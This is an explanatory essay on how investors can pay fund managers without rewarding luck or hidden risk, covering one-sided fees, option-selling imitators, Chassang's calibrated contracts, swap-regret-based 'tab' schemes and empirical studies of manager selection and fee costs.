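Suppose a trustee invests a college's endowment. Each year she can hire fund managers or buy an index fund, which follows the market at almost no cost. She measures every gain or loss against what the index fund would have earned. This year she gives half the money to each of two managers, who charge 20% of gains. One gains $100 and the other loses $100. The endowment has gained nothing overall, but she pays $20 in fees. Under a linear contract, the second manager would pay her $20 for the loss, which would cancel out the first manager's fee.

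One-sided fees also make gambling profitable for the manager. A bet with equal chances of winning or losing $100 earns the endowment nothing on average, but it earns the manager $10 on average.

Many hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools, use a *high-water mark*, meaning that the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund's value passes its previous peak. This stops him from charging twice for the same gain, but if the fund later collapses, he keeps the fees he has collected.

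### Faking a good record

Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill has a good chance of matching a skilled manager's record by selling options. The options they consider pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a steep rise in share prices, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the index by 10% every year. An unskilled one starts with $100 and wants the same record. For simplicity, assume the index doesn't move and buyers pay a fair price for options.

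1. He picks an event that has a 1 in 11 chance of happening this year.
2. He sells 110 options that each pay $1 if it happens. At a fair price, they bring in $10.
3. He keeps the whole $110 in the index fund, so he can always pay what he owes.
4. Ten times in eleven, the event doesn't happen. He has $110 and has beaten the index by 10%.
5. One time in eleven, he pays out the full $110 and the fund is empty.

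The fund is worth $100 on average, so he has added nothing. But until it collapses, his record is identical to the skilled manager's.

A manager who wants to multiply the fund's value by x, relative to the index, sells options on an event with probability 1 − 1/x. He succeeds if the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1/x. Over several years, his chance of success is 1 divided by the product of the yearly multiples. He can therefore match a record of beating the index by 10% a year for five years with probability 62%, and for ten years with probability 39%.

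With a 20% performance fee, the skilled manager earns $2 in the first year, and the imitator earns an average of $1.82. Before fees, the skilled manager's fund is worth $110 and the imitator's is worth $100 on average, so both earn the same fraction of their fund's value. Foster and Young prove that an imitator can always earn at least this fraction under any contract that never makes the manager pay. A trustee who offers skilled managers more therefore also raises what imitators can earn.

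In a longer example, a fictional manager called Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gain above the return on one-year government bonds. He keeps all the money in Treasury bills that yield 4%, and each year he sells options that have a 10% chance of paying out. In a year when they don't pay out, the fund gains 15.5%. Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in five years. There is a 59% chance that the fund closes after five years without a crash and nobody finds out how he produced the gains.

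Foster and Young doubt that real managers do anything so obvious, but they think subtler versions are probably in use. They cite Lo's example of a manager who sells insurance against falls of more than about 7% in the S&P 500 share index. Agarwal and Naik found that many funds that invest in shares have returns resembling those from this strategy. Foster and Young note that this doesn't prove the managers follow it on purpose.

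### Why delayed bonuses don't solve the problem

After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers proposed holding back managers' bonuses for several years or making managers return them after later losses. In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young find that neither measure stops unskilled managers from imitating skilled ones unless investors can also see what the managers hold and how they trade.

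Suppose the trustee pays nothing until the end of the fifth year. By then the skilled manager has turned $100 into $161, and he collects a fee of about $12. The imitator has a 62% chance of collecting the same fee, so he can still expect about $7.60. If the trustee instead pays each year but can take back earlier fees, the imitator at worst ends up with nothing.

A linear contract would remove his profit. In a single year, he would earn $2 ten times in eleven and owe $20 the other time, so he would neither gain nor lose on average by posing as skilled. He would also need $20 of his own to pay what he owed just after his fund had collapsed. The article concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone.

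Investors can restrict a manager's trades as well as set his fee. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* studies a manager who can work to improve his private forecast of market prices. It finds that trading restrictions are essential, because otherwise he can trade in ways that undo the incentives in his fee.

A manager may also take less risk to protect his future fees. In the model in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, even a skilled manager who doesn't mind risk borrows less after poor results, because he would lose those fees if the fund closed. This motive is weaker for an imitator like Oz, who can open a new fund under another name.

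### A running account for one manager

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* proposes long-term contracts in which when the manager is paid depends on his cumulative performance. Chassang (2013), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material*, also changes how much money the manager controls. He aims to give the manager nearly the same incentives as a linear contract would, without ever making the manager pay.

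The trustee keeps two running totals. The first, O, is the amount by which she has overpaid the manager, compared with a linear contract that gives him a share α of gains and losses. The second, M, is what she has missed by not letting him manage the whole fund. She measures it from whichever past date makes it largest. While she has overpaid him, she pays him nothing more, and the share of the fund that he manages is

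αM/(O + αM)

The table shows a manager with a 20% share who gains $100, loses $100 and then makes good choices for four years. We assume he manages the whole fund for the first two years.

| Year | Share he manages | Result if he managed everything | Actual result | She pays him | Overpaid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +$100 | +$100 | $20 | $0 |
| 2 | 100% | −$100 | −$100 | $0 | $20 |
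| 3 | 0% | +$100 | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| 4 | 50% | +$100 | +$50 | $0 | $10 |
| 5 | 75% | +$100 | +$75 | $0 | −$5 |
| 6 | 100% | +$100 | +$100 | $20 | −$5 |

After the loss in year 2, he manages nothing, but he still tells her what he would buy. When his choices do well on paper in year 3, she gives him half the fund. He works off the overpayment in years 4 and 5 and then collects fees again. More bad choices in year 3 would have cost the endowment nothing. They also wouldn't have delayed his return once his choices improved, because she can restart the count of missed gains at any date.

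Chassang proves that the overpayment and the missed gains grow no faster than the square root of the number of periods, so both become negligible per period. In the long run, the trustee earns nearly as much as she would with a linear contract, but she has to offer a somewhat larger share. The guarantee also holds from any later date, whatever has happened before, even if the manager has made terrible choices for a while because of a data error or a bribe.

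The linear contract is the target because the manager can then expect to profit only if the trustee does too. Other schemes lack this property. Suppose, for example, that the trustee pays the manager for accurate forecasts, and he can predict exactly the returns of two assets, one that always gains and one that never does. She would pay him well for forecasts that never change what she should buy.

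Chassang compared his contract with a high-water mark in simulations. In one, the manager's choices would have lost about 100 units between days 400 and 1,000 if he had managed the whole fund. The trustee lost only about 30 because she reduced his share. By day 1,000, a manager with a high-water mark was so far below his old peak that he had no reason to pay for new research, while a manager under Chassang's contract still had a reason to.

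The simulations also show that the approximation can be expensive. A linear contract with a 15% share was enough to make the manager pay for research at the outset, but Chassang's contract needed 30% when the relationship lasted 1,000 days and 25% when it lasted 2,000. The high-water mark contract also gave the manager enough reason to invest at the outset.

Chassang extends the scheme to several managers, who propose portfolios in a fixed order. Each sees the earlier proposals and earns a share of what his portfolio gains beyond the previous one, with the first manager measured against the index. Suppose the index gains $40, the first manager's portfolio gains $100 and the second's gains $130. With a 20% share, the first manager earns $12 on the extra $60 and the second earns $6 on the extra $30. The trustee invests in the last portfolio and again adjusts each manager's influence to control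 overpayments. This works only if she can see what every proposed portfolio would have earned.

### A tab for every manager

Collina and colleagues adapt the idea to a principal who hires one agent at a time and sees only his result. She keeps a tab for each manager, adding his share of any gain and subtracting his share of any loss each time she hires him. She pays only after the last round, when she pays each manager who has a positive balance and forgives any debts.

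If one manager gains $100 and later loses $100, his tab returns to zero and he earns nothing. The tab also reduces what an imitator can earn, by an amount that depends on the number of rounds. The table gives the average fee, for each round he works, of the imitator who sells options. It assumes that the trustee hires him every time and gives him a fresh $100 to invest, and that his share is 20%.

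| Rounds | Fee per round, paid each round | Fee per round, settled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.82 | $1.82 |
| 5 | $1.82 | $1.24 |
| 10 | $1.82 | $0.77 |
| 100 | $1.82 | $0.25 |
| 1,000 | $1.82 | $0.08 |

The imitator's collapses almost cancel his gains over 1,000 rounds, but he will probably have none in five years, so the tab is weak protection for an endowment that reviews its managers once a year. Daily reviews wouldn't help much if the hidden risk shows up only once in several years.

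The tab also doesn't solve the problem of the two managers at the start of the section, because the trustee still pays $20 to the one who gained and forgives the $20 that the other owes. Debts can damage incentives too. A manager who owes $40 and expects to earn back at most $30 gains nothing by working, so he may stop trying or gamble on a big win. The trustee therefore has to choose managers so that every debt stays small.

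### Swap regret

A rule with low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee small debts. Suppose the trustee hires manager A in some years and manager B in others. The table shows what she earned and what she would have earned with other choices if the managers had still invested the same way.

| Whom she hires | Years when she hired A | Years when she hired B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, as she actually did | +$300 | −$200 | +$100 |
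| Always A | +$300 | −$250 | +$50 |
| Always B | +$50 | −$200 | −$150 |
| Always the index fund | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A as before, the index fund instead of B | +$300 | $0 | +$300 |

No single choice, repeated every time, would have earned more than the $100 she made, so she has no ordinary regret. But she would have made another $200 if she had bought the index fund instead every time she hired B.

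*Swap regret* takes such changes into account. It is the most she could have gained by choosing a replacement for each option and making that swap every time. Write i_t for her choice in round t, r_t(i) for the return from option i in that round, and χ(i) for the replacement for option i. Swap regret is the largest value, over all possible χ, of

Σ [r_t(χ(i_t)) − r_t(i_t)]

Ordinary regret considers only swaps that replace every option with the same one, so a rule whose swap regret vanishes also has vanishing ordinary regret, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes. The careful learner whom no free-fall contract could exploit checked his own actions for swap regret.

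Low swap regret keeps debts small because the trustee can always buy the index fund, which counts as a gain of zero. If she has lost $200 in total with manager B, swapping him for the index fund would have left her $200 better off, so her swap regret is at least $200. If his share is 20%, his debt is $40. In general, a manager's debt is at most his share of the trustee's swap regret.

If swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the largest possible debt, averaged over the rounds, becomes negligible. Working under the tab is then almost the same as working under a linear contract in which managers repay their share of losses. Collina and colleagues conclude that any equilibrium under the linear contract is an approximate equilibrium under the tab: no manager can gain more than his share of the swap regret by changing his plan. If the selection rule is also monotone, the trustee's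 policy regret per round shrinks towards zero.

However, the proof has a gap. It shows that a manager's *average* balance, over the rule's random choices, can't be far below zero. But if his balance is equally likely to be $100 above or $100 below zero, it averages zero and the trustee still forgives $50 on average. Showing that forgiveness barely affects incentives requires swap regret to be low in nearly every run, not just on average.

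### Finding a rule that is also monotone

The trustee needs a rule with low swap regret under which better results never reduce a manager's chance of being hired later. The standard rule, which Blum and Mansour published in 2007, lacks the second property. In an example from Collina and colleagues with three options and 100 rounds, improving the first option's result in the first round lowers its chance of selection in the last round from 1.15% to 1.14%. The difference is tiny, but the proof that managers work at least as hard as they would in a guaranteed job requires the property to hold without exception.

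TreeSwap, a newer learning rule published by Dagan and colleagues in 2023, is monotone. It runs several copies of an ordinary learning rule, each updating at a different interval, and averages their outputs. If each copy puts more weight on an option when that option's results improve, the average does too.

TreeSwap requires the principal to see what every option would have returned. Collina and colleagues convert it into a rule for a principal who sees only the hired agent's result, by having her occasionally hire someone at random. The converted rule has a much weaker guarantee. With four options, their formula guarantees an average swap regret of 0.1, where 1 is the best possible return from a round, only if TreeSwap achieves about 0.0006. They prove that average swap regret eventually shrinks to zero but don't say how quickly.

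The equilibrium is also only approximate. A manager who can gain a little by changing his plan might do so, and the theorem doesn't show what happens if several managers do. The trustee's guarantee covers only the plans that would be an equilibrium if managers repaid their losses.

The most practical drawback is that no manager is paid until the end. A successful manager might wait many years, and the trustee could owe him a large sum. Paying positive balances along the way would bring back the original problem. Suppose a manager gains $100 and she pays him $20 at once, which returns his tab to zero. If he then loses $100, he ends with a $20 debt, which she forgives. He keeps the $20 despite gaining her nothing overall, even though she would have done no better by replacing him with the index fund in every round.

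To pay as the work proceeds, the trustee would need low swap regret from every round to the end of the relationship. She would then notice that the index fund had been better since she last paid the manager. Rules with this property exist, but Collina and colleagues knew of none that is also monotone, and the problem appears to be still open. Under Chassang's contract the trustee does pay as the work proceeds, but she can vary how much of the fund a manager controls and can see how his choices do even when she doesn't follow them.

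### What investors gain from choosing managers

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied about 3,400 institutions, such as pension funds, from 1994 to 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but on average these managers no longer beat them after being hired. The institutions fired managers for many reasons, including poor results, but the fired managers typically matched their benchmarks afterward and sometimes beat them. Institutions that replaced a manager would have done about as well by keeping the old one.

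The study measures whether institutions picked managers who went on to do better. It can't show whether the threat of dismissal made managers work harder, so it reveals little about the institutions' policy regret.

The results may have been disappointing because the managers had been lucky or had taken hidden risks. Berk and Green (2004) offer another explanation in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, in which the managers are skilled. Investors send money to managers who have done well, but a larger fund is harder to invest profitably, and investors keep adding money until they can expect no advantage over the index.

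Suppose a manager can beat the index by 6% with a very small fund, and that every $100 million he manages reduces this advantage by one percentage point. He charges 1% of the fund a year. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $500 million, at which point he beats the index by 1% before his fee and matches it after the fee. If good results convince investors that his starting advantage is 8%, the fund grows to $700 million. He earns $7 million a year instead of $5 million, but his investors still only match the index.

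Lim explains in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* that good results, especially early in a career, raise a manager's lifetime income by attracting new money to his fund, on which he earns later fees. An imitator can expect the same reward for as long as his luck lasts.

Both explanations predict that managers will do no better than the index after investors hire them, so Goyal and Wahal's results can't show which explanation is right. A fund's gains before fees are better evidence, because in the example the skilled manager gains $5 million a year for a fund of $500 million, while an imitator gains nothing on average. But the record has to be long enough to include the imitator's collapses.

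Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, measured how much one-sided fees cost investors. Over 22 years, hedge funds' contracts set an average performance fee of about 20% of gains. But investors paid about 50% of the funds' combined net gains in these fees, because losses in one fund or year didn't reduce the fees on gains in another. For example, if some funds gain $100 and others lose $60, a 20% fee on the gains is $20, or half of the $40 net gain. After all fees, investors kept 36 cents of every dollar their money earned above the return on a safe investment.

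The three economists attribute this to one-sided contracts, to investors who chase past returns, and to funds that close after losses instead of earning them back. If the trustee kept a tab for each manager and settled it only at the end, a manager could not keep fees on gains he later lost, even if he closed his fund. But one manager's losses would not reduce another's fee.
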